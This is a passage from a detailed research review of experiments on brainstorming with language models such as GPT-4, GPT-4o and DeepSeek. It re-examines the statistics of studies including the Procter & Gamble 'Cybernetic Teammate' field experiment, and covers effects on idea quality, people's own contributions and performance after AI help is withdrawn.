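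Teams without a model averaged 4.39. Teams that had one throughout scored 0.48 points higher, an effect size of 0.83. That is about twice the gain in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is too weak to credit the newer model with the difference. The task and the participants differed, and with about 30 teams in each condition, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations. The gain was smaller, and no longer significant, when Huang and colleagues used only the scores of the two raters with doctoral training.

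Teams that had the model only for the first 15 minutes did as well as teams that had it throughout. Teams that got it only after the idea-collecting stage scored 0.13 points higher than teams without one, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.74 standard deviations, so it would often have missed a gain as large as the one Li and colleagues found. These teams submitted more proposals, 3.6 on average compared with 2.1, without a detectable rise in average quality.

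Huang and colleagues also counted the ideas each team had written down by the end of the collecting stage. Teams without a model had 3.9 on average. Teams with early access had 19.8, but 18.6 of these came from the model, and members had thought of only 1.3 themselves. The count covers members' written drafts but not ideas they mentioned only in the chat. In the final proposals of teams with early access, about 65% of the sentences closely matched text from the model.

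In both experiments, people wrote down fewer ideas of their own when a model was available. The results on quality seem to differ mainly because the researchers scored different things. Kamada and colleagues scored people's own ideas and found no sign of improvement, while Huang and colleagues scored the team's product, which did improve. The second measure matters more to a company that wants a good product, but it leaves the team's contribution uncertain. No condition had the model produce proposals alone, so the better scores may be due largely to DeepSeek and only slightly to the three students who chose and edited its suggestions.

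### Groups and individuals who both have a model

A team with a model may do better than a team without one, yet no better than one person with a model. *Group-AI Collaboration Enhances Creativity Performance* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*) compared groups with a model, individuals with a model and groups without one. All 96 university students took part in all three arrangements, so differences in talent between students cannot explain differences between the arrangements, as they might in Li and colleagues' comparison. The students worked on an open-ended scientific task that called for many possible applications.

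Groups with a model produced the most creative work on all three measures: usefulness, originality and quality. Zhou and colleagues also coded participants' behaviour and tested what could account for the advantage. They found that groups with a model used it strategically, to generate and explore possibilities, and were selective in combining good ideas from one another and from the model. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed these two behaviours and did not assign them, and a group that is already doing well may find it easier to be selective.

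The comparison with individuals also favours the group because it has more people. In Kamada and colleagues' experiment, participants brainstormed with the model both in groups of three and alone, which allows a rough comparison with a nominal group whose members each have a model. Each person contributed 4.3 ideas of their own in a group and 6.6 alone. Three people working apart would therefore have had about 20 ideas, before removing duplicates, compared with 13 for a group.

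That resembles the old result for nominal groups, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, and participants always worked alone in the last round, when they had had the most practice. The groups' ideas scored significantly higher on some ratings of quality, which is unexpected given the older experiments.

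## Field experiments with teams in companies

Most of the laboratory experiments used students, invented problems or both. Employees know their company's products and customers, and the company may develop a good proposal further. The largest field experiment took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran it with the company, and the journal *Organization Science* published the results as *The Cybernetic Teammate* in June 2026. An earlier study in four other companies found less benefit from a language model.

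### How the Procter & Gamble experiment worked

The 791 participants worked in research and development (R&D) or commercial jobs, and spent a working day in an online workshop. (The 2025 working paper gives 776, the number who also completed the final survey.) Each person worked on a real problem from their own part of the business (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care). One problem was how to persuade people who had never tried a type of product to make it part of their routine.

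The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a model. Every pair had one commercial and one R&D professional, because the company usually staffs early product work that way. The partners met over Microsoft Teams, and one of them, chosen at random, shared a screen and submitted the pair's work. Participants did not know that others were working under different conditions. The best proposals would go to the heads of the business units, with separate prizes for each condition, so people without a model did not compete against people with one.

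The model was GPT-4, except in the July workshop, which used the newer GPT-4o. Everyone began with a short refresher on the company's methods. Those who would use the model then had an hour of training and received a set of suggested prompts. In every condition, participants wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a written proposal.

The people who scored the proposals were business and engineering students or recent graduates, not product managers, although *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes them as experts. About three of them scored each proposal, and they often disagreed. In the working paper, the correlation between evaluators' scores was only about 0.2, although another measure of agreement was 0.45. Since the scoring was blind, their disagreement should not favour any condition, but it adds noise, which makes real differences harder to detect and makes them look smaller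 when expressed in standard deviations.

### Quality

The table gives the main results. It shows quality and positive feelings as differences, in standard deviations, from the group who worked alone without a model. The values in the last two columns are the published differences plus that group's published averages.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Positive feelings | Share in top 10% | Words |
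|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no model | 154 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no model | 115 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with the model | 155 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with the model | 126 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 15.0% | 925 |

All three gains in quality over a person working alone are statistically significant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues express them as improvements of about 6.3%, 9.6% and 10.2%. Scores for novelty, impact and business potential followed a similar pattern. Feasibility did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the evaluators did not find the more novel proposals noticeably harder to carry out.

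The paper's best-known finding is that one person with GPT-4 matched a pair without it. The person with GPT-4 scored 0.13 higher, and the paper's standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.35 for that difference, so at worst that person was slightly behind the pair. This is good evidence that a model could replace a colleague in this task, at least as far as the evaluators could tell.

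For a team that is going to meet anyway, the relevant comparison is between pairs with the model and pairs without it, a comparison the paper's abstract does not mention. These pairs did not differ significantly (p = 0.242). If the model made no difference to pairs, a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time.

The size of the gap and its margin of error follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic:

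- The gap is 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147 standard deviations.
- A p-value of 0.242 corresponds to an estimate about 1.17 times its standard error, so the standard error is 0.147 / 1.17 = 0.126.
- The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.10 to 0.39.

This result does not show whether the model helped pairs, because the interval includes both slight harm and a gain as large as the 0.37 that individuals got. Adjusting for participants' seniority, experience, gender and previous use of AI hardly changes the estimate. With about 120 pairs in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.35 or more. Detecting a true gain of 0.15 would take nearly 700 pairs in each condition.

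The gain for pairs is also smaller than those in the laboratory. Li and colleagues' teams gained about 0.4 standard deviations from GPT-4, just beyond the top of this interval, and Huang and colleagues' student teams gained about 0.8 from a newer model. The Procter & Gamble pairs may have had less to gain because each pair already combined two kinds of expertise.

Some figures in the paper are consistent with this. Among pairs in which at least one member regularly developed new products, those with the model scored only 0.09 higher than those without. Among pairs in which neither did, the gap was 0.31. Individuals gained 0.43 if product development was part of their main job and 0.32 if it was not. But there were few inexperienced pairs, and the 0.31 gap could easily be due to chance.

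### Does the model replace what a colleague provides?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the gains from the model, 0.15 for pairs and 0.37 for individuals, to estimate how it helps. They reason that the gain pairs also get must come from general assistance, which would account for about 40% of the individuals' gain. The other 60% would come from the model doing things that a human partner otherwise does. They present the split as indicative only, but even that overstates the evidence, because the split depends on the difference between the two gains, which is 0.23 with an interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.55. The interval includes zero, so the model may have helped pairs and individuals equally, in which case none of the gain would come from replacing a partner.

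There is better evidence that GPT-4 gave people working alone enough of a partner's knowledge to write a balanced proposal. Commercial staff working alone without it tended to propose marketing ideas, and R&D staff tended to propose technical ones, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used it.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* makes a similar but less convincing argument about pairs. It reports that without the model, pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, as if the more dominant partner had decided the direction. With the model, more proposals fell in between. The paper's measure of clustering was 0.564 without the model and 0.482 with it. A flat distribution, which has no clusters, would score about 0.556, so the evidence that proposals formed two clusters without the model is slight.

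The experiment had no nominal groups, but the published figures for individuals give an estimate of how two people working apart would have scored. Suppose two people each write a proposal with the model and someone chooses one to submit. The expected score is 0.37 if the choice is random, about 0.47 if the person judges only as well as the students in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, and about 0.85 if the person always picks the better proposal. Pairs who worked together with the model scored 0.39.

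Two people working separately, each with a model, would therefore probably have done at least as well as two working together with one. Pairs without a model compare more favorably under the same calculation. They scored 0.24, while two unaided people working separately would have scored about 0.11 if a poor judge chose between their proposals and 0.56 if a perfect judge did. These are rough estimates, and the figures for a perfect judge are too high because part of the variation in scores is disagreement between evaluators. But they provide no evidence that people with a model gained from working together.

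### The best proposals

The paper does report one advantage for pairs with the model. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top 10% overall, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as about three times the chance of a breakthrough, and suggest that firms looking for outstanding ideas may want to combine teamwork with AI. Procter & Gamble was mainly interested in top-quality solutions.

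The percentages correspond to about 19 top proposals from the 126 pairs with the model, 11 from the 115 pairs without it, 12 from the individuals with it and 9 from the individuals without it. Pairs with the model did significantly better than individuals without it, but not significantly better than pairs without it (p = 0.190). Their advantage over individuals with the model was marginally significant (p = 0.061). The analysis was also exploratory, since the researchers registered their main questions before collecting data but turned to exceptional proposals during the study.

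A pair also uses two people. If two people work separately with the model and each has a 7.7% chance of producing a top proposal, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.923² = 14.8%, almost the same as the pairs' 15.0%. The pair's advantage would then be that it delivers a single proposal, whereas someone would have to recognise the better of the two separate ones.

Individuals with the model produced fewer top proposals than expected from the rise in their average score. This is probably because their scores varied less than those of individuals without it, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.85 instead of 1, judging from the standard errors. The model seems to have done more to prevent weak proposals than to produce outstanding ones. Pairs' scores varied about as much with the model (1.02) as without it (0.95).

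### Five ideas, one choice

The researchers also looked at the stages before the final proposal, following Girotra and colleagues' account of what determines a group's best idea. The lists had five ideas in every condition, and the ideas were better on average when people had the model. The gap in quality between the best and worst ideas on a list was about the same in every condition, so the model seems to have improved ideas across the whole list.

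Despite the limit of five, people could still consider more ideas. One of the suggested prompts in the *Cybernetic Teammate* working paper was to list 20 ideas, make them bolder and more different from one another, and then describe each in 40 to 80 words. Someone who used it could choose five from 20, while a person without the model probably had fewer to choose from. Part of the higher average may therefore come from having more ideas.

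The model seemed to do harm only when participants chose among their ideas. Pairs without it picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for pairs and individuals with it. All three groups did better than the 20% expected from random choice. The 13-point difference between the two kinds of pair has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is suggestive but far from certain.

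Choosing the best of five ideas 37% of the time instead of 50% would lower the quality of the chosen idea by about 0.19 standard deviations, if quality follows a bell curve and people who miss the best idea choose at random from the other four. That could be enough to matter. People with the model still selected better ideas overall, because their whole list was better. But poorer choices may help explain why pairs gained so little from the model, since choosing was what unaided pairs did best.

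Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a model tends to agree with its user, whereas a colleague may object. People may also understand an idea less well, and so find it harder to judge, if they did not work it out themselves. The experiment did not test either of these explanations. It is also unclear how many people asked the model to help them choose, though one of the suggested requests was for it to pick and rank the ten strongest ideas.

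### Was it really the ideas that improved?

The most obvious doubt is that evaluators may have mistaken long, fluent text for good ideas, since proposals written with the model were more than twice as long. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that among people without the model, longer proposals did not score higher. This helps, but those proposals averaged only about 400 words, so it is weak evidence of how evaluators react to 900 words of polished prose. Correcting for spelling and grammar mistakes barely changed the results, which rules out only the simplest kind of polish as an explanation. The researchers also had an AI system score the proposals and got consistent results, but such a system may favour text that resembles its own.

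The improvement in the first five ideas is stronger evidence, because people wrote these before expanding one into a proposal. The model could still have helped people describe their ideas more attractively. If length and polish raised the scores, they also raised them for pairs with the model, so the true gap between pairs with and without the model would be smaller than 0.15.

Much of the text in the proposals came directly from GPT-4. The *Cybernetic Teammate* working paper counted the sentences in each proposal that were at least 90% similar to something the model had written. Many participants took more than 75% of their text from the model, while a smaller group took none and apparently used it only to help them think. People whose proposals came entirely from the model had sent it about 24 requests on average, so keeping its text did not necessarily mean accepting its first answer.

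Proposals written with the model were also more similar to one another than those written without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same problems without human help, its answers were even more similar, so the participants had added some variety.

A second objection is that only people with the model had the hour of training, so the experiment compares a model plus training with neither. The researchers found that only 38% of participants used the suggested requests and that those who ignored them did equally well, which makes it unlikely that the requests themselves caused the gain. But discussing how to analyse customers and develop products during the training might help even someone who then didn't use the model. Giving the other participants an hour of training in ordinary brainstorming would have resolved this objection.

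According to the working paper, people in the conditions without a model received the same training after finishing the task, then repeated it with the model. All the main results come from the first attempt, which is the cleaner comparison because the second mixes the effect of the model with that of practice.

The pairs were unusual in that most partners hardly knew each other, they worked remotely, and only one of them controlled the shared document. An established team might do better than these pairs without a model, because its members know whom to ask and when to disagree, but it might also make better use of a model. The setting was realistic for Procter & Gamble, where online meetings are normal, and it made no significant difference whether the commercial or the R&D partner controlled the screen. The experiment is less informative about a team of five in one room, because waiting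 for a turn to speak hinders a larger group more than a pair.

The comparison between individuals and pairs also has a small flaw. When one member of a planned pair did not turn up, the researchers reassigned the other to work alone. Individuals had also worked at the company slightly longer than pair members, about 12 years compared with 10, and more of them came from R&D. The main pattern remains after adjustment for experience and other differences, with gains over an unaided individual of 0.31 for pairs, 0.37 for individuals with the model and 0.46 for pairs with it.

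Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and some of the company's employees were co-authors. Blind scoring and a preregistered plan limit how much these ties could have affected the main results, but they protect the exploratory analyses less.

### The time savings in the working paper

The *Cybernetic Teammate* working paper of April 2025 reported that the model also saved time. Compared with individuals working without the model, individuals with it spent 16.4% less time on the task, and pairs with it spent 12.7% less. Pairs without it took about as long as individuals without it, so they used about twice as much working time in total.

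The regression table in the same paper implies larger time savings, about 31% for individuals and 27% for pairs. That table uses the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to unusually long sessions. A few very long sessions with the model might explain the mismatch, because they would make the average saving smaller than the typical one.

The journal version omits the time results and changes the working paper's phrase "increased speed and comprehensiveness", which described work done with AI, to increased quality and comprehensiveness. The time savings are therefore best treated as preliminary. The typical unaided person needed about 25 minutes, so a saving of 31% is about 8 minutes, and it would take several such tasks to save the hour spent in training.

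### Feelings and confidence

People who used the model felt better at the end of the task. Compared with individuals working without it, their enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations if they worked alone and 0.64 if they worked in pairs. Unaided pairs gained 0.27, about 0.37 less than pairs with the model, and this difference was clearer than the one in the quality of their work. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 relative to unaided individuals, both for individuals and for pairs with the model. They fell by 0.14 for unaided pairs, which was not significant.

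Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model provided some of the social and motivational benefits of a colleague, but there are simpler possible explanations. Participants had signed up for a programme to learn about AI, so those who worked without the model may have been disappointed. The researchers took the first set of answers after participants learned how they would be working, which should remove the effect of their immediate reaction, but disappointment can grow during a task. Novelty may also have affected the answers, since the questionnaire covers only one day with a tool that was still new to many participants.

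Participants with the model were in better spirits but less confident in their results. After submitting their proposals, they were 9.2 percentage points less likely than unaided individuals to say they expected to be in the top 10%, although their proposals were better. They may have felt that the work was not fully theirs, or assumed that others had the same tool. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, teams with ChatGPT were more confident.

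### An earlier study in four companies

*Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes an earlier study by Kian Gohar, who runs the leadership-training firm Geolab, and Jeremy Utley of Stanford University. Teams in four companies in Europe and the United States worked on business problems with ChatGPT, while control groups worked without it. The teams with ChatGPT produced only modestly more ideas, and their solutions were no better overall, but they became more confident in their ability to solve problems.

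The study is now mainly of historical interest. The article was already in print when Gohar discussed it on March 20, 2024, in Marketplace's *The secret to using AI at work?*, so the teams must have used a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. Few employees had much practice with such tools at the time.

The four-company study is weaker evidence than the Procter & Gamble experiment. Its abstract mentions control groups but not random assignment, and without it, the teams that got ChatGPT may have differed from the others beforehand. The comparison across companies is also hard to interpret if their problems were not equally difficult.

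Gohar and Utley have described the results differently in interviews. Gohar told Marketplace that teams with AI had "only modest gains". Utley told the workplace publication Charter that they mostly did worse than unassisted teams, including in the number, variety, novelty and usefulness of their ideas. Utley's account is hard to reconcile with the article, which reports that teams with AI had slightly more ideas. The article's more cautious account seems better to rely on.

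An earlier working paper by the same two researchers found that teams with AI tended to produce fewer very good answers and fewer very bad ones, according to the Financial Times columnist Andrew Hill (*Can AI make brainstorming less mind-numbing?*). Li and colleagues also found less variation among teams with a model. At Procter & Gamble, individuals' scores varied less with AI, but pairs' scores did not.

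Gohar and Utley blame how people used the tool. In ai:sight's *Don't Just Use AI, Collaborate With It*, Utley explains that a team without AI might take 30 minutes to reach a good idea and then develop it further. Teams with AI felt they had a good enough idea after about five minutes and stopped. Gohar adds that a chat window looks like a search engine, so people type one question and accept the first answer. The few teams that explained the background to their problem and went back and forth with the model consistently got better ideas.

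This account is plausible, but it is based on what teams chose to do. A team that takes the trouble to explain its problem to a chatbot is probably also more motivated and would have done better anyway. Other researchers have since directly tested one of the practices the two recommend, thinking alone before turning to the model.

If teams with ChatGPT did tend to stop early, the design of the Procter & Gamble experiment would have reduced the problem. Participants had to write five ideas, choose one and develop it, so they could not stop at the first acceptable answer. They had also just spent an hour learning to use the model, which was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Any of these differences could explain a better result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time within the same company.

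But the two studies disagree less than they appear to. The strong result at Procter & Gamble was for people working alone, who did better with a model than without one. Gohar and Utley compared teams with a model to teams without one, and for that comparison the Procter & Gamble data are also consistent with a small gain or none.

Confidence rose in the four companies and fell at Procter & Gamble, but the two studies asked different questions about it. A team may feel more capable of solving problems with ChatGPT and still doubt that its proposal will rank in the top 10%, especially if it suspects that everyone else is using ChatGPT too. Utley told Charter that the people most satisfied with the process had done least well. If he is right, a company that judges such a tool by asking its teams how the session went could encourage the least productive way of using it.

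## Experiments that separate people's own ideas from the model's

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, teams with early access to a model wrote down five times as many ideas as teams without one, but their members thought of only a third as many themselves. A list that combines people's ideas with a model's gets longer whenever the model adds more ideas than people leave out. Its average quality rises whenever the model's ideas are better than theirs, even if nobody on the team thinks of anything better.

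How much it matters whether an idea came from a person or the model depends on what the tool is for. A company that only wants a good product can ignore where the ideas came from, unless the model alone would have done as well and saved employees' time. People's own ideas matter more when they have information that the model lacks, such as why customers returned last year's product, or when they will later have to come up with ideas without help.

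### A model that posts ideas on a shared board

*When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025) studied 96 students in an information systems course at a Swiss university. They worked in 23 groups of up to five, each with its own problem related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. For 15 minutes, they wrote short, anonymous ideas on an online board, and they could also talk. In live sessions, every idea appeared on the board immediately. In the other sessions, students wrote in rounds and saw one another's ideas only when the next round began.

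Half of the conditions also included GPT-4o, which posted ideas without being asked. In live sessions, it added one idea for every three from the students, and in the other sessions it added two per round. A label marked these ideas as AI-generated.

The model's ideas scored 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students' ideas scored 0.44. This gap of about 1.3 standard deviations is far larger than most differences in this field. The two human raters agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.45), but the average of their ratings correlated at 0.70 with scores from software trained on human judgements of originality. If a board has three student ideas for every one from the model, its average is 0.49 even if the students' ideas are no more original than usual. The students' average could fall to 0.38 and the board would still look slightly more original than one without the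 model.

In live sessions, students produced fewer ideas of their own when the model was present (−0.61 standard deviations, 94% interval −1.22 to −0.07). In rounds, there was no clear change (0.16, interval −0.37 to 0.67). La Scala and colleagues suggest that the model's ideas interrupted students' thinking as they appeared on the board, much like production blocking. Students who worked in rounds had quiet periods between rounds.

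This explanation fits the pattern, but the pattern depends on one classroom. Each of the four conditions had its own room, with a facilitator and about six groups. Students produced ideas at about the same rate in three of the rooms and faster in the fourth, where they worked live without the model. The paper's other finding on fluency, that working in rounds slowed down groups without a model, also depends on that room. A livelier facilitator or a few talkative groups could have produced both results. The students had also chosen their own groups and picked their problems days earlier, and at least one group had already brainstormed.

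The interval for the live sessions is also too narrow, because the analysis treats the 96 students as independent even though they worked in groups. The groups averaged about 4.2 members. If the ICC were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 3.2 × 0.2 = 1.64, and the interval would be about 28% wider, or roughly −1.39 to 0.08. Any ICC above about 0.09 would make the interval include zero. La Scala and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few groups for a reliable group-level analysis.

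They also conclude in their abstract that seeing the model's ideas made students' own ideas less original. The estimates are −0.17 in live sessions (interval −0.44 to 0.10) and −0.24 in rounds (−0.51 to 0.01), and both intervals include zero. The claim has some support, because both estimates are negative and the interval for their average, about −0.2, just excludes zero. But this analysis treats the 426 student ideas as independent, when each group supplied about 18 of them on a single problem. An intraclass correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 2.8 and widen the interval for the average to roughly −0.5 to 0.1. Seeing the model's ideas may slightly reduce originality, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

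Students rated their experience as more enjoyable and more practically useful when the model took part. La Scala and colleagues argue that novelty alone would have raised mainly the enjoyment ratings. However, people who enjoy a tool may rate everything about it more generously. When students explained whether the application had influenced their group, only 4 of 63 comments concerned the AI's contributions, so it is hard to tell what they liked about the AI.

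Some teams dislike a model that interrupts. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), a participant called an early version of the AI, which posted ideas unprompted, "patronising". Participants felt less anxious and more in control with a later version that responded only when asked, and fewer than 25% of the final ideas came from the AI.

### One person with a model on request

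Even a model that makes suggestions only on request can displace some of people's own ideas. In the ten-minute food-waste experiment in *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, 37 participants could ask GPT-3.5 for suggestions and 38 worked without it. Almost all were informatics students. They worked alone, so the model could not affect them by changing how a group behaved.

| Measure | Without the model | Own ideas, with the model | Joint list |
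|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas (median) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Categories covered (median) | 3 | No significant difference | 5 |
| Novelty, 1 to 7 (mean) | 2.88 | No significant difference | 3.40 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 (median) | 4.43 | No significant difference | 4.90 |

The joint list was significantly better than the unaided list on all four measures. Participants' own ideas were no better than the unaided list on any measure, and there were significantly fewer of them (p = 0.015). The drop of one idea is uncertain, because the experiment could reliably detect only larger effects, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. But it is consistent with the drops that Kamada and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found in teams.

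Most of the improvement seems to have come from the model's ideas. Participants copied 177 of its roughly 600 suggestions. Among participants who had the model, between 40% and 45% of the ideas on their shortlists of four came from it. The share across all participants, including those without the model, was 21%. The model's shortlisted ideas had a median novelty score of 4.0, compared with 2.8 for people's own, and a median usefulness score of 5.2, compared with 4.6. Shortlists with more of the model's ideas scored higher.

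People still contributed by rejecting about 70% of the suggestions. The suggestions they kept may have been better than the rest, but the experiment had no model-only condition, so it can't show how much this selection helped.

The evidence that participants' own ideas were no better or worse is fairly weak. With 75 people, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, the gain for individuals at Procter & Gamble. The shortlists are also biased in favor of people who had the model, because only their stronger ideas beat its suggestions to a place on the list, and the analysis left out four participants who chose none of their own. GPT-4's count of good ideas on the full lists avoids this problem and also showed no significant difference. The experiment can't rule out a moderate gain or loss, but it found no sign that the model made people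 more inventive.

Many participants nevertheless said that the model had inspired them. Those who reported more inspiration had longer joint lists that covered more categories, but they did not have more or better ideas of their own. They may have felt inspired because the joint list was growing, much as members of an ordinary group can mistake a busy session for a productive one.

### Is it a cost if people make less effort?

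Social loafing is a problem in a human group because colleagues must do the missing work or accept a worse result. Leaving work to a model burdens no colleague, so research on virtual assistants has introduced the term "smart loafing" for reducing one's effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. This may be sensible if the result is at least as good.

The food-waste experiment matches this definition only in part. The results improved, and one participant said "I became lazy", but on average people with the model found the task about as demanding as people without it. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the questionnaire's six scales, which include mental demand and effort. The overall difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the model could still have made the task moderately less demanding.

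*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* proposes that participants shifted their effort from producing ideas to reading and judging them. One participant described the session as "more likely a reading task" than brainstorming. People who requested more suggestions from the model had fewer ideas of their own. Reading may have taken up their time, or they may have requested more suggestions because they had run out of ideas.

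If effort does move in this way, people with a model spend more of their time judging ideas, which they often do badly. The groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment could barely recognise their best ideas, and pairs at Procter & Gamble seemed to choose less well when they had a model. People who judge suggestions all day might improve with practice, but ten-minute experiments are too short to show that.

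Losing people's own ideas also does more harm in some settings than in others. Reducing food waste is a general problem that needs no special knowledge, so the model could easily replace one student's fifth idea. But an engineer who stops contributing after reading three of the model's suggestions might leave out the one fact that rules out all three. The food-waste experiment could not detect this kind of loss.

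*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found no sign that programmers used the effort a model saved them to think harder about the problem. They worked more productively with a model, but they generated ideas significantly more often, and for longer, without one. Those who did the thinking themselves and used the model to write or check code had more creative moments and produced more varied solutions. This difference may partly reflect which programmers chose to work that way.

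Using a model may also make people feel less responsible for the ideas. In the food-waste experiment, none of the 37 participants who worked with a model took full responsibility for the joint list, and only 6 did so for their final four ideas, although they had made every choice themselves. The more of the list the model had written, the less responsible they felt. In a company, someone has to defend an idea against objections, and a person who merely accepted the idea may be less willing or able to do so.

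### Performance after the model is gone

If people get used to leaving the work to a model, they might do worse without it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 460 people recruited online. They did the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a tire or a pair of pants. They had two minutes for each of three objects. One group had no help, the second saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and the third saw seven strategies, such as asking what would happen if you removed part of the object. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a fourth object without help.

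While the model's help was available, it did not make the submitted ideas significantly more original (p = 0.151). Participants were free to copy the model's ideas, which scored 3.25 on a five-point scale, nearly half a point above those submitted by the people who saw them. They apparently preferred their own ideas, whereas in the food-waste experiment the joint list improved because people accepted many of the model's suggestions.

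In the final round, people who had seen the model's ideas did not differ detectably in originality from those who had never had help (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had seen strategies were significantly less original (p = 0.009). If the analysis counted each participant once, that p-value corresponds to a drop of about a third of a standard deviation. Their ideas were also more similar to one another. The number of ideas did not differ significantly between the three groups.

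Kumar and colleagues warn that help from a model may harm people's independent creativity. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because only the strategies had a detectable after-effect. The group that received ideas, which is what most people ask a chatbot for when brainstorming, showed no measurable harm. This is surprising if the danger is that people stop thinking for themselves, since the strategies left all the thinking to them. Participants may have grown tired of working through the instructions, a possibility Kumar and colleagues raise along with dependence on the model. They may also have kept trying to apply half-remembered instructions to the new object.

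A second experiment, in which 640 people tried to solve word puzzles, showed a similar pattern. In each puzzle, they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". For the first three puzzles, GPT-4o gave some participants the answer and gave others hints, which were related words with encouragement to look for a link. The rest got no help. Everybody then worked on two puzzles alone. Participants who had received hints did 10.6 percentage points worse than those who had never had help (95% interval −18.6 to −2.7), while those who had received answers did not do significantly worse (p = 0.682).

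The analysis appears to count each person's two puzzles as separate observations. If the two results had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.2 and the interval would be about −19.3 to −1.9, which still excludes zero. But a puzzle with one right answer has little in common with brainstorming, and people in both experiments had used the model for only a few minutes.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, randomly assigned 61 students to work with or without ChatGPT (GPT-4) for five days. Each day the students did an alternate uses task and proposed new features for a product. On the fifth day, students with ChatGPT had a total novelty score of 39.8 on the alternate uses task, compared with 14.8 for those without it. The total adds up the scores of all a student's ideas, so longer lists tend to score higher.

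The next day everyone worked without ChatGPT, and the gap almost disappeared (17.6 for former users and 13.0 for the others, p = 0.053). Liu and colleagues describe this as creativity falling back to its ordinary level. They also conclude that ChatGPT limits people's creative capability in the long run, but their scores do not support this. Former users did no worse than the others, and the few differences that approached or reached significance favoured former users. A follow-up on day 30 is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in novelty in the text but a significant one in a table (p = 0.038), again in favour of former users.

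ChatGPT did seem to have one lasting effect, which was to make users' ideas more alike. On day 30, the average cosine similarity between former users' ideas was 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group, although the two groups had been almost equal at the start. Former users may have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT gave and kept producing them. Each group had about 30 students, so a few with similar habits could also have contributed to the gap.

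Recent experiments on other kinds of work have had mixed results on how people perform without AI after using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit of using AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, with no evidence of harm among people with either more or less education.

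The finding about giving up could matter for brainstorming, where ideas come more slowly after the first few minutes and people must decide whether to keep trying. Kumar and colleagues' participants produced as many ideas as people who had never had help, but they had only two minutes per object and so little opportunity to give up. A longer unaided session would be a better test, especially with teams, since colleagues might keep each other going or all stop at once.

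## Experiments that replace a human partner with a model

In several experiments, some people brainstormed with another person while others worked on the same problem with a model. The comparison can help someone choose between asking a colleague and using a model. It does not show whether adding a model helps a team, because nobody in these experiments had a human partner and a model at the same time. A model might help two colleagues even if it is a poor substitute for either of them, or add little even if it is a good one.

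### Taking turns with a person or with GPT-4o

*Creative or Uncreative Partner*, accepted by *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, reports a preregistered experiment that Clin Lai, Simone Luchini, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Roger Beaty ran at Pennsylvania State University. They randomly assigned participants to a human partner or GPT-4o, and compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of one person and the model. The pairs did the alternate uses task and wrote short stories, taking turns so that each partner contributed about half.

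In *Q&A*, an interview by McAuliffe (2026), Beaty said that pairs with the model found about 12 uses per object and human pairs about 10. The model's ideas averaged about 13 words, compared with three for people's. Pairs with the model seemed more original, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the ideas. The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, so a modest advantage for either kind of pair remains possible.

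When the researchers pooled the ideas from all the pairs, those from human pairs were much more varied than those from pairs with the model. The design made some difference likely, because GPT-4o supplied about half the ideas in all 72 of its pairs, while 136 different people supplied the ideas in the human pairs. But people's own ideas were also more varied when their partner was human. Variety increased during the session in both kinds of pair, but more consistently in the human pairs.

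Lai and colleagues conclude that working with the model harmed people's own creative responses. The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't include people working alone for comparison. Human partners may have improved people's responses while the model had no effect. The food-waste experiment slightly favors this explanation, since people's own ideas were about as good with GPT-3.5 as when they worked alone.

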